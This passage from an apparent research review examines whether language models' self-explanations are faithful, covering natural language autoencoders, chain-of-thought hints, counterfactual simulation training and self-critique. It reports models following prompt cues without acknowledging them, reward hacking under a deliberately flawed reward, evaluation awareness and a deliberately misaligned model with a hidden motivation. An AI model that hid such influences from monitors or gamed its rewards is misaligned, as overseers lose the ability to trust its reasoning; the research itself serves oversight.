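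In the third and most serious test, Claude had to write entirely false statements related to the text. For a text about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Its statements were not always false, and it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly.

After training, another Claude model split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim for accuracy, with partial credit. Zhang and Turner call accurate claims "plausible", by which they mean true of the text, not just believable.

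| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE when reading Claude's summaries | Final FVE | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's best guesses (control) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the reconstruction gap between the NLA with the false start and the control, but narrowed the accuracy gap only slightly. The NLA with the false start ended with about a tenth as many accurate claims as the control. The control became much less accurate as its reconstructions improved, consistent with later results from Lek and colleagues.

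The Carthage results offer some reassurance that reconstruction can remove material unrelated to the activation, such as an opinion that Claude adds to everything. But it is much less able to remove a falsehood that varies with the text, because such a falsehood can carry information.

### How false text can rebuild the right activation

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a few accurate words may be enough, especially words about the final token. In one test, the text broke off mid-word at "exer". The control described it as marketing for the rehabilitation of elderly people, and the other NLA described a book about exercise. Both descriptions were mostly wrong, but both quoted "exer" and predicted a word like "exercise".

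*Some observations about NLA explanations*, an analysis of 40,000 explanations from Anthropic's NLA for Gemma 3 12B, supports this account. Most had three short paragraphs, covering the kind of document, a nearby passage and the final token. Removing the first two paragraphs hardly affected reconstruction, but removing the third made it much worse. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA from only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 despite a shorter training run.

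*NLA Thought Anchors* reports instead that the first sentence of an explanation mattered most. It used activations from a model working toward an answer, whereas the Gemma analysis used activations from random tokens, so which part matters most may depend on where the activation comes from.

The other explanation is that the false claims may follow a pattern. Claude presumably makes different false claims for a text about textiles than for one about banking, and a reconstructor could learn which claims go with which texts. This would resemble the mislabelled French animals. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

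In a quick follow-up experiment, an NLA started by trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing them. It quoted badly, and its explanations read like loose imitations of the original, but it also reached an FVE of 0.67. Several very different kinds of writing can therefore earn nearly the same reward.

Zhang and Turner used one small, fairly old model and a small dataset, and their NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's best. They report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. That NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of theirs. The false start might do less harm in a more capable model, but nobody has yet published the same experiment on one. However, the control's loss of accuracy does not seem specific to their set-up. Lek and colleagues found unsupported claims in about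 76% of cases even for released NLAs with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

### Themes, repetition and independent checks

Before these experiments, Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), had given advice about confabulation. It recommended reading explanations for their themes, not for single claims, and confirming findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

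Both rules are sensible, but neither protects much against a false warm start. The false explanation of the exercise text was also roughly on theme. Repetition is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbaliser writes every explanation and could repeat a mistake.

Explanations are more credible when independent evidence confirms them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using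 the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

NLAs also helped in an auditing game, in which an automated investigator had to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved strangely. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, investigators with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools. Most of these investigations failed, but an occasional correct lead can be useful if an auditor can check it.

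Šekrst and Geld object that explanations are easiest to check in the cases where checking matters least. Auditors can confirm an account of a language mix-up by inspecting the training data, but they have no such record of a model's hidden aims or of whether it secretly believes it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, an explanation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me," although Opus 4.6 had not written anything like that. The researchers could not observe the model's belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it. Explanations mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and generally less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Changing the model's activations directly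 also moved this measure in the expected direction.

This is reasonable evidence that the explanations track something related to testing. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state registering only artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the measure is not calibrated, so explanations mentioning testing in 20% of transcripts would not imply that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

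### Claims about the model's own reasoning

Most checks for confabulation compare an explanation with the text the model was reading. This is convenient, but people want NLAs to provide information about the model's reasoning, which isn't in the text.

Denamganaï began with an easier problem, testing whether readers could use an explanation to choose a true account of a conversation. The wrong choices were either accounts of other conversations or fluent accounts with one or two facts changed. A score of 0% meant doing no better than with an explanation of the wrong conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, readers scored between 58% and 74% at finding the right conversation. When a language model had to reject the altered accounts using the explanation, it scored only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored between 92% and 100%.

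Denamganaï then tested whether the explanations revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also found that results on a similar test improved little after early training, and suspected that the activations might contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's classifier suggests that, at least in those two models, the information was present in the activations but missing from the explanations.

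Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a test closer to ordinary use, in which an AI agent predicted whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Giving the agent an NLA as well as the transcript did not improve its predictions. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

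An explanation can even describe reasoning that the verbaliser made up from the problem. Hu and Greenblatt, whose work Bazzani and Mossing cite, had models answer competition maths problems immediately, without written working. On the easier problems, 76% of the explanations before Gemma's correct answers contained at least a hint of a suitable method, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. Hu and Greenblatt then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem statements, without access to the activations. The best of ten invented explanations produced reconstructions as good as those from the real one. A single invented explanation was usually worse, so the real explanations did carry some additional information. But a good reconstruction does not require knowledge of how the model solved the problem.

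### Chalnev's version and activation oracles

Chalnev independently reached nearly the same design and described it in March 2026 as a cycle-consistent activation oracle. An activation oracle is a model trained on examples with known answers to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a text is positive or negative. For the warm start, Chalnev trained the model on such questions and on predicting nearby words. The model then learned to write open-ended descriptions through a round trip from activation to text and back, using GRPO with a KL penalty.

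On Qwen3-8B, Chalnev turned each description back into an activation and could pick out the original activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, one description kept the general situation but changed the people and objects, so that Alice giving apples to Bob became Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also tested simple multiplication. The descriptions never gave a correct two-digit answer, although a linear classifier could read the first digit from the activation every time. Chalnev concluded that the method rewards guesses about the surrounding text and doesn't necessarily reward good descriptions of the activation. A classifier is better when an investigator already knows what to look for.

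Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in NLAs not needing a question, as oracles do. Asking an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Rephrasing a question also changed the scores of the oracles they trained by about 10 percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a fabricated reason involving memorable brand names.

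The comparison does not clearly favour NLAs, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried starting an oracle from a trained verbaliser, but starting from a model trained to reproduce the preceding text often worked as well and took less compute. In Denamganaï's test with close rivals, a reader scored 19% using an oracle's answers and 12% using an NLA's explanations. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, neither tool helped.

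### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must choose a single vector. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right still average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before, and the useful information goes unrewarded.

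Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose "right". The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its explanation makes the noise easier to remove, averaged over many noise levels. The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary training by accuracy on 12 kinds of question about the text and by the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

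| Model | Accuracy, ordinary NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept the explanations about equally informative and prevented most of the growth in confabulation. But well over half of the claims still lacked support, and the new reward does not measure whether a claim is true.

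A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* changed the reward for an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B to include a check for exact matches with the text. Named entities became more accurate, and reconstruction did not get worse.

Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score explanations for accuracy and added the score to the reward. Doing this throughout training reduced the number of false claims but made the explanations vague. For example, given a text about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with the accuracy reward described only a "likely university setting".

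Using the reward only for the last 50 steps worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. However, the explanations became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted directly into the model's activations. This may point to a limit of the remedy, because the judge could check claims only against the text and sampled continuations of it, and was instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state.

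## Scoring reasoning by whether it predicts the model's other answers

Claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about a text, but experiments can often test their consequences. If a model attributes its answer to a professor's opinion quoted in the prompt, deleting the opinion should change the answer, whereas deleting an opinion its reasoning never mentions should not. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question.

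### Cues that change answers without a mention

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models changed their answers to match a suggestion in the prompt, such as one from a supposed expert, without mentioning it in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in 2025. In those tests, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

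Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

They also depend on whether the reader checks the reasoning text or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text contained an acknowledgement but the answer shown to the user did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

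Hints in these tests are usually stated openly in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models and varied where the hints appeared and how explicit they were. For example, a question about resettling refugees came with signs of the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The signs were either a short summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

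When answers followed the preference, the reasoning did not always record a decision to tailor them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool result than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between the user's message and the tool result ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing models to name their sources did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring for seven models, but for four of them mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the preference came from the user's message.

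### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts turned the deletion test into a training method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST). For cues, a round of training works like this:

1. Take a question with two possible answers and add a cue that favours one of them, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The altered question is the same question without the cue.
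2. The model answers both versions separately, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. Another language model, the simulator, reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction matches the actual answer.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning while keeping the answer. The simulator tests each rewrite, for up to ten attempts. A rewrite that passes becomes a positive example, and the misleading original becomes a negative one.
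5. Training makes the positive examples more probable and the negative ones less probable.

For a question x, let r⁺ and y⁺ be the reasoning and answer in the positive example, and r⁻ and y⁻ those in the negative one. The loss is

L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the text, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined. The weight R depends on a baseline simulator, which is given the question and the answer but not the reasoning. If adding the reasoning changes the prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the example gets a weight of 5.

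The baseline is necessary because a simulator can often predict the answer without reading the reasoning. The training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 35% of questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, so always predicting "same answer" would be right about 65% of the time. Training can also make a model's answers more consistent from one question to the next, which would make them easier to predict even if the reasoning became no more informative.

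### Measuring detection with G-mean

With cues, the simulator is in effect a monitor that tries to detect when the cue changed the answer. Its recall is the share of changed answers that it detects. Its specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it correctly leaves alone. Hase and Potts combine them in the geometric mean, or G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

A monitor with a recall of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.95 has a G-mean of √0.285, or about 0.53. Its accuracy would be much higher, about 85%, if the cue changed 16 answers in 100, which is the average for gpt-oss-120b with the cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing. But a monitor that never flagged an answer would be right 84% of the time. Its G-mean would be zero, as would that of a monitor that flagged every answer.

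### What the training improved

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b separately on four datasets covering logical entailment, two kinds of ethical question, and law. They used up to 1,000 training questions from each and repeated every experiment five times. On new questions with the training cues, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points, while the baseline stayed about the same. On the entailment questions, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. Those figures imply a G-mean gain of more than 50 points, which is outside the reported range, so they may come from a different calculation. On MMLU, G-mean rose by about 35 points, though Hase and Potts call this an accuracy gain in their summary.

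They also trained models on MMLU and tested them in less familiar conditions:

| Test | Model | G-mean before | G-mean after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen cues | Qwen3-4B | 35% | 61% |
| Unseen cues | Qwen3-235B | 35% | 70% |
| New dataset: school science (ARC) | gpt-oss-20b | 55% | 90% |
| New dataset: medical exams (MedQA) | gpt-oss-20b | 25% | 72% |
| Cues against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53% | 57% |

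The clearest failure is in the last row, where the cue marked an answer as wrong, for example with a fake programmer's comment. The model learned the training examples perfectly but hardly improved on new questions with the same cues. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly, which may be the reason.

The gains were also small when a language model wrote a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least", rather than just removing a cue from the original. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, but the baseline shows that not all of this came from better reasoning. The benefit of reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on entailment and from 1.5 to 3 points on one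 ethics dataset. On the other ethics dataset and on law, the baseline also improved, so the answers had simply become easier to predict. There was no gain on MMLU.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the altered one, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and it often guessed wrong. A model can't usefully explain its response to a change it can't foresee. The large gains therefore come from an unusually easy case, in which the prompt contains one conspicuous item and the model only has to say whether it mattered.

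Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight attempts per question and rewarded the good ones. G-mean reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours with reinforcement learning. Rewriting also did better on unseen cues, with 81% against about 67%, and left the length of the reasoning almost unchanged, while reinforcement learning increased it from 137 words to 187. This advantage depends on successful rewrites, which were nearly always possible for cues but only 70% to 80% of the time, at most, for the generic questions.

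Hase and Potts also raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points just by describing the simulation test in its prompt, compared with 36 points from training. The model could apparently already report some of the influence of cues, but usually didn't.

### Verbalisation fine-tuning

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had already used rewriting to train a model to acknowledge cues before it learned to exploit them. Whenever a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer and the model didn't mention it, they took the model's reasoning from the version without the cue and had Claude edit it to acknowledge the cue and end with the answer the cue suggested. They then trained the model on these edited examples, a method they call verbalisation fine-tuning.

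They then used reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward, which the model received for giving the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. The table shows averages for cues not used in fine-tuning. A hack is undetected if the model follows the cue without acknowledging it.

| Preparation | Acknowledged cues, before reinforcement learning | Acknowledged cues, after | Undetected hacks, after |
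| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

None of these preparations prevented hacking. All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time, and the preparations changed only how often a reader could tell that they were doing so.

Hase and Potts found that CST raised G-mean by 27 points on gpt-oss-120b, while verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. CST had higher recall and fewer false alarms. But Turpin and colleagues designed verbalisation fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning, and about half of the rise in acknowledgement came during reinforcement learning. The comparison seems to have left out that stage, so it probably understates what verbalisation fine-tuning can do when used as intended.

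### Behaviour instead of the input as the standard

A solution to Janet's duck problem could pass a round trip just by repeating the question. CST mostly prevents this because the simulator already has the question and must predict the model's answer to a different one. CST checks that prediction against the answer the model actually gave. The simulator also stays fixed during training, so it can't learn a shared code with the model, as CycleGAN's networks did with each other.

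Reasoning that only restates the question can still count as faithful if the answer is easy to predict without it. Such reasoning gets a low weight in training, and comparison with the baseline shows that it contributed nothing. A rise in the simulator's accuracy therefore means little without the baseline.

### Learning a stock admission

The model might also learn to repeat a set phrase instead of learning to report its reasoning. CST carries this risk because its rewriting instructions specify the form of the admission. If the cue changed the answer, the rewrite must include a strong argument for the answer the model gave without the cue, followed by a statement that the cue is the reason for changing it. If the cue had no effect, the rewrite must state that it had none.

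The trained models learned this formula. On a legal question about a man who sets fire to waste paper in a restaurant, Qwen3-235B argued for answer A, then wrote that it would defer to the Stanford biology professor Robert Sapolsky and change its answer to B.

The results rule out the simplest version of this worry, that the model always attributes its answer to the cue. Such a model would have a specificity of zero and therefore a G-mean of zero. The trained models must have learned something about when cues matter, including cues they had never seen.

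But training may have changed how the model reaches its answers. One physics question asked how strongly the Sun would pull on Mars if it were twice as massive, and a comment marked the wrong answer as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply asserted the marked answer. Afterwards, it worked out that the answer was wrong and followed the comment anyway. The new account may well be accurate, but it would describe a new procedure. In Pres and colleagues' terms, training may have moved the behaviour toward the description as well as the other way round. Someone monitoring the model benefits either way, but a higher G-mean does not show that the model has become better at observing itself.

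A large weight rewards the model for following cues as well as for mentioning them, because an admission can help the simulator most when the cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant, and they warn that a higher weight could raise it.

Stock admissions did appear in other experiments. After verbalisation fine-tuning, Llama claimed an influence in only 3% of the cases where an unfamiliar cue had made no difference, but late in reinforcement learning it mentioned the cue almost every time. The average of its recall and specificity peaked at 77% and then fell to 57% (chance is 50%). Its admissions also became less informative, often mentioning that it had a hint but not what it would have answered without one. Turpin and colleagues point out that constant admission was nearly the right policy by then, because the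 cue almost always decided the answer. They expect a more realistic mixture of tasks to prevent constant admission, which seems likely but needs testing.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) found the opposite weakness in models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning without such preparation. These models mentioned the hack inconsistently in their reasoning, and usually only in passing.

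Karvonen and colleagues provide the plainest example of a stock admission. They trained Qwen3-8B to write open-ended explanations of its own behaviour, then asked it to judge personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. Its explanations attributed the verdict to the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had not. Both figures were 1% before training. Counting admissions alone would suggest a large improvement in honesty, although the admissions carried almost no information about whether the opinion had affected the verdict.

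### What a correct prediction shows about the cause

Even a selective admission is only indirect evidence about what produced an answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model that passes could still prove inconsistent after another edit to the prompt.

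An example from Karvonen and colleagues shows how much the score depends on the choice of edit. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When they moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A simulator that relied on the stated reason would predict the model perfectly unless an edit changed the order.

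*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the prompt must affect the answer only through the written reasoning. A model could settle on the professor's answer at once and then write an accurate account of having deferred. The simulator would predict the model's behaviour correctly, even though the reasoning had played no part in producing the answer. That account would still be faithful in the sense of reporting the real cause, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether a cue mattered, but not for someone who hopes to catch a bad decision while the model is still reasoning towards it.

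Predictive value is still worth having, and untrained models already provide some. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed only in age. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

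If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because accuracy rose by 5 of the 20 points it could have risen. The models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

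Karvonen and colleagues got less encouraging results when they studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. Untrained models' explanations did not help a simulator at all. After training, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Much of the difference is probably because a long conversation offers many more possible causes than a short table of patient data.

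### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they dropped explanations and trained models to predict directly. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

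Each experiment of this kind provided a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 such questions about themselves. Both then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts. They also got better at judging whether a planted cue had changed their answer, although no training question targeted that. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes" in the personal disputes. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. It was much less selective with cues in exam questions, answering "yes" in 83% of the cases where the cue had mattered and 53% of those where it hadn't.

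A model could predict its own answers by using information available only to itself, called privileged access, or by learning facts about its habits that any observer could learn. Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. They found no sign of it, since each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

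Other results conflict with this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learn to explain their own computations more accurately than other models learn to explain them. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues can't fully explain the disagreement. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that on varied material a model must first learn its own general habits, which takes more data than they had.

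Training also changes the model, so answers recorded beforehand may no longer describe it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on such answers still predicted their own changed behaviour better than they predicted the behaviour in the training data. This is hard to explain if they had only memorised facts about the models before training. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this drift with a KL penalty, which kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

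## Training models to critique and report on their own answers

A model may predict its own answers well without being able to identify which are right. To judge an answer, the model needs a standard to compare it with, just as students needed the correct definition to grade what they had recalled. Methods for training self-critique differ mainly in the standard they use.

| Standard | One round of training | Main weakness |
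| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own opinion | The model answers, criticises its answer and revises it. Any reward depends on the model's approval | The model can approve its own mistakes |
| Other attempts by the same model | The model answers several times. An attempt earns reward for agreeing with the majority, or for winning comparisons that the model judges | The attempts can share a mistake |
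| A reference answer | The model critiques an attempt. Training keeps the critique only if its verdict is right, or keeps a revision only if it reaches the reference answer | A verdict can be right for a bad reason |
| A verifier | A test, such as running a program, shows whether the attempt works. The critique earns reward for a correct verdict or a successful revision | The test can miss faults |

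### Critique without an outside standard

In Self-Refine (2023), a model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it, often several times. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, point out that Self-Refine relies only on what the model already knows and saves nothing for later questions.

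In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself. The model answered each question twice, and the reward included a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer on the second try. Without the bonus, a model can earn the same reward by answering well the first time and repeating that answer. The method needs known correct answers only during training.

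Later results mostly match those of Huang and colleagues. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge code, then had it write ten programs for each problem and judge each program 64 times. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts still did not improve accuracy.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B to judge and revise its own answers to competition problems from AIME 2025. Its verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, and revision raised the accuracy of its answers from 14.4% to 14.5%. If those answers were a fair sample, calling every answer wrong would have been right about 86% of the time.

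### What reflection changes

Reasoning models now often check their work unprompted, with phrases like "Wait" or "Let me double-check". Franklin similarly checked his draft, but he compared it with the original, and the model has no original to look at.

*First Try Matters* (2025) measures what these reflections do by comparing successive answers within a single chain of thought, across eight models. A reflection counts as corrective only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Most reflections simply confirmed the answer the model already had, so the first answer largely settled the final one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the reverse of what would help. (Confirming an answer isn't always pointless, since a check that finds nothing wrong can justify more confidence. But it doesn't make the answer more accurate.)

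*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) looks even earlier in the chain. The researchers had models predict the answer from their first reasoning step alone. When this prediction was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. This must be partly because hard problems make both errors more likely. The models also wrote about as much when the prediction was right as when it was wrong. This is better evidence that they reason at length out of habit, since the length hardly depended on whether they needed more reasoning.

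*Illusions of reflection* (2025) tests models on an open-ended task and reports systematic cases in which an attempt made after reflection fails in the same way as the first. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning and found that verifying and backtracking had contributed very little to the new successes.

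Much of this evidence comes from fairly small open models, and stronger models may correct themselves more often. But the results are a good reason not to treat the amount of reflection in a chain of thought as a sign of careful reasoning.

### Training on critiques with the right verdict

If untrained reflection does little, developers can train models on the reflections that work. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had models answer maths problems and critique their own answers. The researchers kept only critiques that reached the correct conclusion, whether the original answer was right or wrong, and trained the models to write such critiques.

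The model got better at answering questions even though its training included no ordinary question-answer pairs. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7%. Training on the same number of its own correct solutions raised it only to 59.1%. The method barely helped models with 1.5 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o scored reflections from 0 to 10. A reflection that found fault with a correct step or approved a wrong one could score at most 2. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 65.1%. In a test with a smaller model, combining these scores with a reward for correct answers worked better than either alone.

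It is harder to say whether the reflections themselves improved. Wang and colleagues measure this with an effective reflection ratio:

Effective reflection ratio = reflections in correct responses / reflections in all responses

The ratio counts words such as "wait" without checking whether they led to a correction. If every response contained the same number of reflections, the ratio would equal the accuracy, so it would rise whenever the model got better at maths, even if its reflections stayed the same.

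Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 55.6% of AIME 2024 problems correctly, but only 26% of its reflections appeared in correct responses. Wrong responses must therefore have contained, on average, about three and a half times as many reflections as correct ones. This is compatible with *First Try Matters*, which counts only reflections that come after the model has reached an answer. A model stuck on a hard problem may write "wait" many times before reaching one.

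Another of their tests is more direct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and got 23.3% right, or seven problems. Other models then critiqued and revised its answers once. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of problems:

| Model that revised the answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before critique training | 1 | 2 | 20.0% |
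| After critique fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 33.3% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9 | 1 | 50.0% |

This large gain is useful, but it may come more from solving the problems afresh than from finding the errors. The revising model could already solve 55.6% of these problems by itself before training, and 63.1% after it. Even the best reviser would have done better by ignoring the first answer and starting again. Seeing a weaker model's solution seems to have made the untrained model more likely to make the same mistakes, and training mostly made it harder to mislead.

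Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, used the filter differently, to build long training examples. Their model made 64 attempts at each question and wrote four reflections on each attempt, and they kept only the reflections with a correct verdict. They then joined several attempts and reflections into each example, with phrases such as "Let me reconsider" between them and a correct attempt at the end. They trained the model on these examples, then trained it further using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

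The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on puzzles with three numbers and tested it on puzzles with four to six.

| Preparation | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| SkillFactory | 2.8% | 25.1% |

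The SkillFactory examples at first taught the model little more than surface imitation. It reflected and retried, but it solved barely more puzzles than before and did slightly worse on average across all the tasks tested. Reinforcement learning then made this habit useful. This suggests that a stylistic habit can be a good starting point if later training rewards results.

The gain was partly specific to puzzles whose answers are easy to check. Sprague and colleagues scored the trained model's verdicts with F1, which combines the share of relevant answers it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On three-number Countdown, F1 was 0.96 for recognising right answers and 0.92 for recognising wrong ones. On three-digit multiplication, the scores were 0.35 and 0.81.

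They consider reflection broadly effective because the scores for wrong answers were all above 0.8. But if 70% of answers are wrong, a checker that rejects every answer scores 0.82. The low score for right answers suggests that the model had not learned to check its work in general.

### Rewarding the critique itself

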